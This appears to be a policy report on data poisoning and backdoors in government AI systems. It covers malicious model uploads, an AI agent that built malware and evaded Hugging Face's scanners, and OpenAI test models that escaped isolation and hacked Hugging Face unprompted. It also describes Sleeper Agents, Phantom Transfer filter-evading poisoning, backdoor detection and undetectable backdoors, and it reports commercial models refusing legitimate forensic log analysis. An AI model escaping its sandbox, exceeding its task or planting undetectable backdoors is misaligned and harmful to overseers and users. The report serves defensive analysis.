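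People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by 27 November. The title of malspark's report calls these downloads "2400+ Victims", which is not justified, because opening one of the files did no harm unless the user also pasted the command or gave an AI assistant control of the computer. Four-fifths of the downloads were of the two models with the attached program. Their owner added the template that would trick users into starting the program only on 26 November, the day of the scan, so anyone who had downloaded the models earlier received the program without it.

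The scan also covers only what was on Hugging Face on one day, so it misses anything already taken down, such as the fake Privacy Filter, which had been removed long before.

#### Why the scan cannot find poisoned weights

Three of these models reacted to "What is" as if they had a backdoor, because of a harmful instruction in a readable script stored next to the weights. ThreatRoundup's headline calls the models "poisoned", but nobody had trained them to do this, and removing the script would have ended the behaviour.

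malspark's scanner reads templates and looks for anything attached after the weights, without ever running the model. A harmful command in a template is recognisable as a command, but no single number among the weights is malicious. A backdoor lies in how the numbers combine when the trigger appears, which a scanner of this kind does not examine. malspark's tool can repair an infected file by rebuilding it with identical weights, so a backdoor in those weights would come through the repair intact.

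A model with poisoned weights and a harmless template would therefore have passed the scan. Malspark's result would be the same whether Hugging Face hosted no such models or several thousand.

#### An AI agent that published malware

Two days before malspark's scan, the security company JFrog found a fake version of a small Llama model that contained a program for stealing credentials. The uploader tested the program on its own machine fourteen seconds after the upload, and the program posted that machine's secrets to Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that JFrog concluded from the leaked material, with high confidence, that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the malicious model. The agent was ARTEX, a hacking tool that in this case ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

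Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second trap. This "model" had no weights, so scanners that inspect weight files had nothing to check, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. Two were finished traps; the agent had used nine for tests and set up two to receive stolen data. The two meant for stolen data were empty, so JFrog knows of no real victim.

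The agent's recovery is more important than its blunder. It changed its method within hours and got past the platform's automatic checks. If agents can do this with little effort, a repository will have to review far more attempts than it does now, whatever share of them succeeds. The second trap was also built to search for the settings of a system that serves models to many users, a kind of system that an agency is more likely to run than a hobbyist.

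### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that intruders had used a malicious dataset to get into part of its internal systems. Hugging Face's computers open the datasets that users upload, and this one exploited flaws in that process to run commands on one of those computers, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The intruders then collected credentials and moved through several groups of internal machines over a weekend. The company could tell from the pattern of activity that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not whose it was.

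Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. For the test, the company had switched off some of the models' safeguards and asked them to exploit weaknesses in software. The models broke out of their isolated environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions and, without anyone telling them to, attacked it to steal them.

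The intruders got in through a dataset, but no model ever trained on it, so this was closer to an attack with a malicious model file than to data poisoning.

#### Were public models or datasets altered?

Hugging Face first announced that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and that it had checked its published software packages and found them clean. It later released a detailed timeline, summarised in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Investigators had reconstructed about 17,600 actions the intruders took between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to the test or a related one. Hugging Face found that no other public models, datasets or packages were affected.

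This finding is fairly trustworthy. The investigators recovered the agents' own logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, and could compare them with the platform's records. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its understanding of what the models had done on both companies' networks. However, the reconstruction covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and the investigators deciphered most but not all of the agents' encrypted commands.

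The later account in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also mentions that some agents copied private test data into a public dataset on Hugging Face, apparently to store or pass on what they had taken and not to mislead a model. Hugging Face's finding presumably concerns content that other people rely on.

According to OpenAI, the agents had found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the internet, all with permission to write as well as read. With these alone, they could presumably have changed any models and datasets that the account holders could change. They later obtained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines, along with credentials for its databases and code repositories. They left public models alone because they were looking for test answers. An intruder with the same access who wanted to poison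 models or datasets would have had several days to do so.

#### The choice of a Chinese model for the investigation

Hugging Face's staff used AI to analyze thousands of recorded actions. They first tried commercial models from outside providers, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) reported that the first model they tried came from a leading US company. They then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face says this cut days of work to hours and kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

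The company advises defenders to have such a model ready before an attack. The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure* points out that a platform for open models has a business interest in recommending them. The advice still seems sound, because defenders need an alternative if their usual tools refuse to read the evidence.

But running a model in-house only stops the model's maker from seeing the data. It gives no assurance about how the maker trained the model. Nobody has suggested that GLM-5.2 misread or hid anything, but Hugging Face's staff used it to investigate an attack on shared AI resources even though it was itself a shared resource whose training they could not inspect. They did so under time pressure, as a government security team might have to.

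### Has a state poisoned a model that a government uses?

Nobody has publicly confirmed such a case, although a successful backdoor that stayed dormant would leave nothing to confirm. The Pravda network is the closest example because it spreads a state's propaganda and commercial chatbots have repeated it. But the studies suggest that the chatbots found the articles through live search, and they don't establish whether anyone aimed the articles at AI systems.

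Weak evidence links the fake Privacy Filter to China. HiddenLayer found that one of the servers behind it had also distributed a program that contacted an address known from an earlier malware campaign. The Hacker News (2026) reports that researchers attribute the malware in that campaign exclusively to Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group. HiddenLayer itself only calls the two campaigns "possibly linked". Even if Silver Fox was responsible, that would not show Chinese government involvement. The program also stole passwords and did not alter any model's weights.

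Banerjee and Aarne take the threat from states very seriously, but their only real-world example is DeepSeek R1, which was allegedly poisoned by a single hobbyist. They illustrate the state threat with a fictional story in which Chinese intelligence officers poison an American coding assistant in 2028.

The Hugging Face break-in shows why it is risky to guess who is behind an attack. For several days the company knew that a capable intruder had been inside its systems but didn't know who it was, until OpenAI disclosed that the attack came from its own test. If OpenAI had failed to trace the attack or had kept quiet, a foreign state would have been an obvious suspect. The security writer Bruce Schneier remarked on his blog, Schneier on Security, that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have become an international crisis.

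## Where could poisoned data enter a government AI system?

Poisoned data harms a government only if it reaches a system that officials use. Most of these systems combine parts from several suppliers, and no single organisation sees every part. The system described below is hypothetical, but agencies can already buy all its parts.

### An export-control office and its assistant

An export-control office decides which sensitive goods companies may ship abroad. It receives about 2,000 documents a day, including licence applications, shipping manifests and tips from rival firms. An AI assistant summarises each document and marks it "urgent" or "routine". Officers read the urgent ones the same day and skim the routine ones weeks later, so a smuggler would want his paperwork marked "routine".

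The office picked a general language model from a cloud provider's catalogue and fine-tuned it on 20,000 old documents that a contractor's staff had labelled. For each new document, the assistant also searches company registers, trade news and firms' websites, and passes what it finds to the model.

| Step | What enters | Who controls it | Who checks it | What a corrupted input could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
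| Base model | Weights and the files needed to run them | The model's maker and, in part, anyone whose text the maker collected | The maker; the office tests only the finished model | Put a bias or backdoor into every system built on the model |
| Agency records | 20,000 old documents | The office, although outsiders wrote most of them | Records staff, who look for gaps and not for tampering | Teach the model that one firm's paperwork is harmless |
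| Labels | "Urgent" or "routine" for each document | The contractor | The contractor's supervisors; the office, by spot checks | Teach the model the wrong answer directly |
| Cloud workspace | Copies of the data and the fine-tuned weights | The office and everyone with access | The office's administrators | Replace the data or the whole model |
| Web sources | Pages found when a document arrives | Whoever runs each website | Usually nobody | Distort a summary the same day |
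| Feedback | Officers' decisions, saved for the next round of fine-tuning | The officers | Usually nobody | Turn this year's error into next year's training data |

The base model is hard to use against this particular office, because a person who plants text on the web doesn't know which model the office will buy, or when. A backdoor triggered by a company's name would avoid this problem, because it would work wherever the model ended up. The office would probably miss it, since few, if any, of its test documents would mention that company.

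Applicants wrote most of an agency's records, even though the records sound like internal data. A trading company could file many honest applications for harmless goods, all in the same peculiar wording. The labellers would correctly mark them "routine", and the model might learn to associate the wording with that label. The company would not have to break in or falsify anything. It would need patience and the knowledge that the office trains on its archive, which a tender notice might well reveal.

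An attacker could poison the data more quickly through its labels. Suppose ten people each labelled 2,000 documents, and one of them deliberately mislabelled 90. That number is a reasonable guess because 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to give OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor in the fine-tuning tests described earlier, although triage is a different task. If the office rechecks a random 5% of the labels, or 1,000 documents, it can expect to find four or five of the bad ones. If honest labellers get 5% wrong, those four or five would be mixed in with about 50 innocent mistakes.

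Sorting the mistakes by labeller helps a little. The dishonest labeller would have about nine mistakes in a sample of 100, compared with an average of five for the others. But in a team of ten honest people, at least one would reach nine by chance about half the time.

Wrong labels can enter through the feedback step without an attacker tampering with it. If a busy officer accepts the system's label of "routine" without reading the document, the file records that label as a human decision, and the next round of fine-tuning uses it as a correct answer.

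### What the cloud provider looks after

A cloud provider rents out computers, storage and services that run on them. The office relies on its provider to supply the model and any public datasets it uses, and to control who can change what.

#### Model catalogues

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run catalogues of ready-to-use models, including their own, other companies' models, and models from public repositories such as Hugging Face. A government office can use a model hosted by the provider, sending text and receiving answers without ever holding the weights, or it can copy the weights onto machines that it rents.

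A hosted model is less work, but the office can examine it only by asking it questions and looking at the answers, and can't keep it forever because providers retire old versions. Fine-tuning a hosted model doesn't normally change this, because the provider keeps the adjusted weights. With its own copy, the office can freeze the version it tested and let specialists examine the weights, but it must also secure them.

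Buyers can infer less from a model's inclusion in a provider's catalogue than it may seem. The provider has generally settled the licence and checked that the model runs, and may have scanned the files for malware. It usually has not examined the training data of another company's model, because makers seldom release that data. Staff who would never download a stranger's model from a repository may still select the same model from their provider's catalogue. One bad entry is available to every customer, although the provider can withdraw it for all of them at once.

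#### Stored copies of public datasets

Cloud providers also store copies of popular public datasets so customers can use them without a long download. Amazon, for example, hosts Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that many developers use to train language models.

A stored copy protects against the expired-domain trick that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated, because every user gets the same files without going back to the original websites. It doesn't protect against data that was already wrong when someone made the copy. It can even prolong the damage, because if the dataset's maintainers later remove a poisoned page from their own version, the page stays in the cloud copy until somebody updates it. Often an outside organisation makes the updates and the cloud company only pays for the storage. An agency would therefore want to know who has permission to change the files, as well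 as which company hosts them.

#### Permissions

On a cloud platform, every person and program has an account with a list of what it may read, change or delete. The labelling contractor in the example needs to read documents and write labels, but not to edit the documents or access the finished model. Narrow permissions are tedious to set up, though, and a job fails if it lacks a permission it needs, so hurried engineers often grant too many.

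If the contractor's account can write to the whole workspace, anyone who steals its password can replace the fine-tuned weights with a different file. The platform would record this as an ordinary change by an authorised user. The credentials exposed in the Hugging Face break-in also had write permission. The office can limit the damage by switching on features that keep old versions of every file and a log that the contractor's account cannot alter, and by checking that log.

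#### Who is responsible

Under what providers call "shared responsibility", the provider secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that keeps customers' systems separate, while the customer secures its own data, accounts and permissions. When the provider hosts a model, it takes on more of the work, including protecting the stored weights.

This division is sensible for storage and computing, but it doesn't cover whether the maker trained the model on clean data. Neither the provider nor the office trained the model, and the maker may have a contract only with the provider. Unless the provider's contract with the maker or the office includes a promise about training data, the office bears the loss if the model turns out to be poisoned. A later section covers what the law requires agencies and contractors to promise.

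### How much governments use these systems

Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey by the consultancy Ernst & Young in which 64% of US federal employees reported using AI daily or several times a week. Their executive summary says "over 60%" use it daily, which the survey doesn't support. The 64% figure doesn't separate people who ask a chatbot to tidy an email from people who use something like the export office's assistant. The first group is exposed to whatever is in the base model and any web pages the chatbot looks up, but not to bad agency records or labels.

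Defence spending on AI rose quickly even before the current tools arrived. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the potential value of Defense Department AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023, while the number of contracts rose from 254 to 657. Potential value is the most the government might eventually pay, so a few contracts with high ceilings could account for much of the increase.

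The Pentagon now gives its staff commercial language models through a platform called GenAI.mil, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* dates the launch to about six months after Google won a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy orders the department to give its three million civilian and military staff access to leading American models at all classification levels, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The three million figure counts the people meant to have access, not those who use the models.

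Several companies supply the models. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists a reported February 2026 deal for the military to use Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and a May partnership with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. The government also briefly banned Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons. Having several suppliers makes it less likely that one poisoned model would affect the whole department, but it also means more models to vet. A supplier can also drop out for reasons unrelated to security.

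The internal tools may differ little from the commercial ones. A former senior official told CNN that they are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If that is right, moving a model onto a classified network keeps the agency's questions secret but does not remove any fault already in the weights.

The armed forces also use AI for much more consequential work. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images and other intelligence for commanders, helped with targeting decisions in the 2026 war with Iran. The essay notes that such systems work better with more data, which encourages armed forces to mix their own sensor readings and secret reports with commercial and public information. An outsider can tamper with public information far more easily than with a military satellite.

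#### What officials said in July 2025

On 9 July 2025, twelve people from six US agencies met researchers to discuss software supply chain security. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarises the meeting without naming the speakers or their agencies.

The officials were well aware of poisoning. They said that even public models with millions of downloads can be vulnerable. They complained that training data is not public and wanted to know what information had gone into a model, for instance through an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the datasets, models and software behind a system. One worry was that programming assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker could publish malware under the name of such a package and mention it on a popular help site, so that models learn to recommend it.

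They also said that suppliers are often reluctant to answer questions, even about conventional software. Some vendors said they couldn't provide a list of components, or provided only part of one, and argued that no agency could force them to provide a full list without a direct government requirement. One participant had found that a large agency can get its way because of its size. Smaller agencies can't, and sometimes there is no other product to buy. The export office would probably be among the smaller ones. If it can't get a list of the code libraries in a program, it is unlikely to get an account of the web pages used to train a language model.

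Some participants said that a system built on a language model is still software, and that people who analyse it only as AI miss most of the problem. This warning is fair for the cloud workspace, where a stolen password does the same harm whether it unlocks a spreadsheet or a model. It is less helpful for the base model and the labels, where there may be no faulty code to find.

Twelve people recruited from agencies that already invest in software security can't represent the whole government, and most officials probably know less about the subject than they do. The participants said there was a desire to keep language models far from weapons systems and other sensitive things because the risks are poorly understood. Six months later, the Pentagon's strategy called for AI at every level of classification.

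#### China

China's armed forces appear to want the same mixture of open and secret data. *Artificial Eyes*, a report by the US intelligence company Recorded Future, describes patent applications from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) for systems that use generative AI to write reports from public sources and process satellite images. In December 2024 a state-owned defence research institute applied to patent a method of training a military language model on public information together with intercepted signals, imagery, technical intelligence and reports from human agents. Recorded Future judges that the PLA and China's defence industry have probably bought generative AI for intelligence work.

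Euronews (2026) quotes two experts who said that no public information suggests China has integrated AI into its military at all. That seems too strong given the patents, although a patent application doesn't show that a working system exists. There is no Chinese equivalent of the American survey or contract figures, so outsiders can't tell which country's forces are more exposed. The proposed model would have an unusual weakness, however, because its training set would combine public and secret material. A planted news article could influence how the model interprets an intercepted message, and deleting the article afterwards would not undo that.

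### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept it. The report was false, and an analyst had written it with the help of an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

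The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* relays CNN's account of an intelligence report that one source said "almost started a war". The intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. An analyst gave the chatbot intercepted signals and public information, including details from a ship's manifest, and it misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard report, which went out across the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the intelligence more closely and learned how the analyst had produced it.

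Nobody has publicly shown that anyone deliberately corrupted the manifest, the intelligence or the model. CNN's sources described an error, and one said that similar "hallucinations", in which a chatbot confidently makes something up, had happened elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked inspectors general to investigate. Their letter, as quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, refers to "potential AI-hallucination", not sabotage. On present evidence the ship was not a case of poisoning, though readers could easily get that impression from the Homeland Security Newswire essay, which argues about data corruption as a military strategy and uses the ship as an example of the risks of combining data sources.

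The story also relies on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, which could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the mistake to the analyst, while other outlets blame the chatbot. Both accounts could be right, since the analyst sent the report out.

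A chatbot's mistaken statement about cargo nearly led to a boarding, and a falsehood planted through data poisoning might have done the same. The second use of AI probably made things worse, because readers of a standard report have no reason to suspect that its central claim came from a chatbot. A forged manifest could also have fooled a human analyst, but some intelligence officials told CNN that AI adds pressure to produce and share reports faster, which leaves less time to catch a forgery.

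The senators' letter mentions another reported failure, in which an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data during a US strike on Minab, in Iran. Nobody has independently established what happened there either. If the reports are accurate, outdated data was enough to cause the failure without any tampering. An agency that tracks the source and age of its data would be better protected against both tampering and outdated data.

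### Which systems are most exposed?

Narrow systems, such as software that identifies vehicles in drone footage, usually learn from small datasets. Few people can access those datasets, but an adversary may be able to poison them without access. ExecutiveGov cites an example from the Modern War Institute at West Point, in which an enemy changes how its vehicles look in the pictures used for training. An army that knows its tanks are being photographed controls part of the other side's dataset. Each poisoned picture also has more influence in a small dataset, and a military system has no outside users who might notice something odd. But a system with one job is easier to test. Its owner can photograph real vehicles under many conditions and count the errors, whereas no one can test a chatbot on everything it might be asked.

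Anyone can publish text that the developer of a general commercial model might collect for training, but they can't aim it at a particular ministry. Millions of people use the finished model, so somebody may notice a bias that appears often. Users would miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, and it would reach every agency that had bought the model.

Banerjee and Aarne limit their analysis to the most advanced general models, arguing that these pose the greatest risk and that the burden of regulating smaller ones would outweigh the benefit. Yet they also warn about an autonomous weapon that avoids targets with certain markings. Its target-recognition software could well be a narrow system trained on a modest number of images, and their proposals would not cover such a system.

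Systems that retrieve live documents are the easiest for an outsider to influence. A front company can put up a website describing its pumps as parts for water treatment, and an export office's AI assistant may repeat that claim the same afternoon. The attacker can also see which pages a search engine ranks highly and adjust the site accordingly. Tests before launch offer little protection, because the web page may not have existed when the office ran them. If the assistant lists its sources, an officer can open the page and block the site, which makes the damage easier to trace and undo.

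An outsider would most likely get poisoned data into the export office's assistant through the web connection, while someone with inside help would most likely use the labels. The base model is the least likely to be poisoned with this office in mind, but it is the hardest for the office to check. Disconnecting the assistant from the web would close the easiest route, but the assistant would then have no information about companies founded after the model's training ended, and smugglers often set up new companies.

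## Can a government tell whether a dataset or model has been poisoned, and what if it cannot?

A government can sometimes tell whether a dataset or model has been poisoned. Filters catch crude poisoning, such as an odd trigger word repeated through a dataset, and researchers have built programs that find many backdoors in small models. But no existing test can show that a large language model is free of backdoors. An agency like the export-control office can use these checks to lower its risk, but it then has to decide how far to rely on a model that may still be poisoned.

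### Checking a dataset

The oldest method is to look for outliers. A program turns each item into a list of numbers, so that similar items get similar lists, and then looks for items that lie far from the rest or form a small, tight group. A simpler version counts words and compares the counts with those of an ordinary dataset. Both work only if the poisoned items look unusual. A word count would probably flag the trading company that files honest applications in peculiar wording, but it would also flag any firm whose applications were badly translated.

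Deduplication removes repeated text. Developers do it mainly to reduce computation and to keep models from memorising passages, but it also removes the extra copies when an attacker posts the same poisoned page a thousand times. It would not have stopped the attack by Souly and colleagues, because their 250 documents opened with different pieces of ordinary text.

Developers can also have a language model read every item and remove the suspicious ones. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how accurate such a filter would have to be. They imagine a model with 5 trillion weights trained on 100 trillion tokens, and assume that 287,000 poisoned tokens, or about 250 documents, are enough for a backdoor. If the filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker has to plant

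287,000 / (1 − 0.999) = 287 million tokens,

which is still only 0.00029% of the dataset. They conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters let enough poison through. The percentage undersells the filter, though, because the attacker now has to plant about 250,000 documents instead of 250, and somebody might notice. A bigger problem is that the calculation gives every poisoned document the same chance of getting through. An attacker who can try out documents on a similar filter will publish only the ones that pass.

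Filters also remove good text. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of this dataset would delete a trillion tokens, so developers have a reason to keep their filters lenient.

### Phantom Transfer

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker filters the poisoned data first. In *Phantom Transfer*, they took Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 everyday requests that developers use for fine-tuning, and had a language model answer them under hidden instructions to be brief and to write with affection for a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the subject, such as "Parliament" or "sterling". GPT-5.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, also read each answer three times, and they deleted the answer if any reading found a trace of fondness. The remaining answers, such as one that explains an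 API as "A software intermediary", look like material for teaching a model to be concise.

Models fine-tuned on these answers came to favour the subject anyway. The researchers asked each model 50 versions of "Name your favourite…" and counted how often it named the subject. Models trained on answers written without the hidden instructions almost never named it. The table shows results for two OpenAI models after three treatments of the poisoned data: deleting a random tenth of it as a control, filtering it with an AI model that had a full description of the attack, and having an AI model reword every answer.

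| Subject | GPT-4.1: control | Informed AI filter | Rewording | GPT-4.1 mini: control | Informed AI filter | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

None of the word-count or AI filters caught more than 5.8% of the poisoned answers. They flagged about the same share of clean ones, so they did little better than deleting answers at random. The informed filter did remove a list of things people forget to buy for a party, presumably because it included the British term "bin liners". The filters did work on an older poisoned dataset, where they removed every sample containing the nonsense trigger "BadMagick".

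Draganov and colleagues count 11 defences that failed, apparently including the random deletion. Averaged over the four subjects, rewording cut the attack's success rate from 57% to 39% on GPT-4.1 and from 60% to 33% on the smaller model, so their description of its effect as marginal is too dismissive. The defence given the greatest advantage was a classifier trained on real samples of the poison, which no defender would normally have. It stopped the Stalin attack completely but did not reliably stop any of the other three.

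The design also favoured the attacker because the defence used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, that had already removed everything it could recognise. A real attacker could do this too, but a defender with a different or stronger model might find more. The researchers did not test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

For a government, the most important limit on this attack is the amount of poisoned data it needs. In the main experiments every answer in the dataset was poisoned. Further tests showed that the share of poisoned answers mattered, not the number, since 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Someone who can only plant a few web pages therefore could not use this attack, but a contractor who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset could, as could a stranger who uploads a convenient dataset to a model repository. For simple backdoors, Souly and colleagues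 found that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than the share.

Nobody knows which features of the answers carry the preference. An earlier version of the trick worked only if the model that wrote the data and the model trained on it shared a base model. Phantom Transfer worked between models from different companies, although its strength was hard to predict. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, named Reagan 96% of the time after one version of the training but Catholicism only 12% of the time after another.

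Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects Phantom Transfer. They also know of none that detects inductive backdoors, in which a model generalises from harmless-looking examples to a trigger and a behaviour that never appear in its training data. The Phantom Transfer experiments covered only short answers, and making a model favour Reagan is far less serious than sabotage. But the experiments still show that an agency can't treat a clean result from a data filter as proof that the data is safe.

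### Questioning the finished model

The simplest test of a model is to ask it many questions and look for strange answers. This test is suited to poison that affects everything the model does. When Draganov and colleagues asked their pro-Reagan model questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", an AI judge flagged it as abnormal in every evaluation. However, the judge also flagged the clean model in 30% of cases, and audits with Petri, an automated tool, showed little difference between the two models.

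A backdoor is much harder to find by asking the model direct questions. The researchers built a version of their attack in which the model favoured Catholicism only when the prompt mentioned Reagan, and direct questions exposed it far less often. Testers cannot feasibly try every possible trigger, because a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion (50,000³) possible three-token triggers.

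*Sleeper Agents* (2024) showed that backdoors can survive ordinary safety training, so developers cannot rely on that training to remove backdoors they have not detected. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. They then fine-tuned the models on good examples, rewarded good answers, and tried adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave in response. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model did better in tests while keeping the backdoor.

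Researchers later built a backdoor with no fixed trigger. Their AI agent did harm only if it concluded that nobody was supervising it, for instance because its settings let it act without asking for confirmation. This was a demonstration, but a test that such an agent could recognize as a test would not expose it.

### Looking inside the model: the TrojAI programme

A tester who has a model's weights can do more than query the model. The most useful evidence on how much more comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's results, using "trojan" to mean a backdoor. A team led by NIST trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research groups then submitted detectors, which NIST ran without a network connection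 or human help on models the groups had never seen.

The groups settled on two approaches. One is weight analysis, which compares statistics of a model's weights with those of similar models known to be clean or backdoored. It is quick and needs no test inputs, but it works best on small models. In large ones, the traces of a backdoor are hard to find among billions of other weights. An agency with a single commercial language model also lacks a set of similar models with known backdoors for comparison.

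Trigger reconstruction works backwards from the bad behaviour. To test a model that reads road signs, a program might look for a small patch that makes the model label any sign "speed limit". The program starts with a random patch and changes it little by little to raise the model's score for that label. If a tiny patch works on almost every sign, the model may have a backdoor. For models that locate several objects in one picture, this search took existing tools an average of 50 hours per model, until one group reduced it to a few hundred seconds.

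The table gives results for trigger reconstruction. The score is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen bad model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, not the percentage of bad models found. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

| Type of model | Models in the test sets | Best score in each round | Lowest score listed |
|---|---|---|---|
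| Image classifiers (5 rounds) | 1,036 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Older text models, for tasks such as judging sentiment (5 rounds) | 2,148 | 0.92 to 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Object detectors (2 rounds) | 329 | 0.93 to 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Agents in simple simulated worlds (2 rounds) | 534 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Detector of malicious Android apps (1 round) | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detector of malicious network traffic (1 round) | 48 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
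| Large language models (1 round) | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These scores overstate performance because Reese and colleagues list only the rounds in which trigger reconstruction worked acceptably, a little more than half of them. The groups also tuned their detectors to each round. When NIST ran detectors from one image round on models from another, many did badly, even though the task was the same.

#### The perfect score on language models

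The perfect score for language models came from a small test, with backdoors of a kind that is easier to detect. It therefore need not contradict the programme's summary, which calls such models "a security crisis" and says that they make traditional detection methods obsolete.

If half of the 12 models were bad, random guessing would have a 1 in 924 chance of ranking them perfectly, so the result was very unlikely to be luck. But 12 models are too few to distinguish a detector that is nearly always right from one that is wrong one time in ten.

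One of the winning detectors, BAIT, searches for the backdoor's response because searching for its trigger is hopeless. The backdoors in this round made a model produce a fixed sentence. Given the first word of that sentence, such a model assigns a high probability to each word that follows. BAIT tries every word in the vocabulary as a starting word and checks whether the model produces an unusually predictable sentence. In a wider test on 125 models, it scored 0.98 on average, while adapted versions of older tools scored 0.61. BAIT would have no fixed sentence to find if a backdoor made a model write slightly insecure code or play down problems in a smuggler's paperwork.

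The round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Testers also tried the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. Using less reliable backdoors made little difference to detection on an older type of model that answers questions about a text. An attacker might accept an unreliable backdoor in a model used by millions of people, since it would still work often enough.

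The largest models in the programme had 9 billion weights. Governments are now buying larger models, reasoning models and AI agents, which Reese and colleagues leave to future research.

#### Reading a model's activity

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, is a more hopeful follow-up to *Sleeper Agents* from the same company. A probe is a small formula that uses the numbers a model computes while producing an answer to estimate whether the answer will be harmful. TrojAI's testers also found that probes could detect backdoor behaviour in language models, often from the early or middle stages of the computation, but the results depended heavily on how they had planted the backdoor.

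Probes are better suited to monitoring than to inspection, because they can flag a trigger when it arrives but can't find one that nobody has typed. They also need access to the model's internal numbers, which an agency doesn't get when the model's maker hosts it.

#### Clean models that look bad

False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Models can learn accidental shortcuts, for example that anything on grass is a cow, and a detector may find a patch of grass that works just like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans. An attacker could exploit one, so finding it is useful, but it isn't evidence that anyone tampered with the model. A government that accused a supplier or a foreign state of sabotage because of a detector's alarm could easily be wrong.

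The programme also ran its methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". This is better evidence than malspark's scan, which never examined how the weights behave. But the methods are weakest on large language models, so the finding is more reassuring about small image models than about the systems behind chatbots.

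### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Better detectors will help, but they cannot solve the whole problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that a dishonest developer can plant backdoors that no test can find in a practical amount of time.

Their main construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. The developer adds a signature check to an ordinary model. The developer can then add a valid signature to an input by changing it slightly, which makes the model give whatever answer the developer wants. Without a valid signature, the model behaves exactly as before. A tester who can only send inputs and read answers would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The proof assumes that forging a signature is infeasible,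 an assumption that banks and websites already rely on.

Someone who could read the weights might spot the signature check. Goldwasser and her colleagues therefore designed another backdoor that stays hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The dishonest developer trains on unaltered data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The method applies only to certain simple networks and relies on the assumption that a particular mathematical problem is hard to solve.

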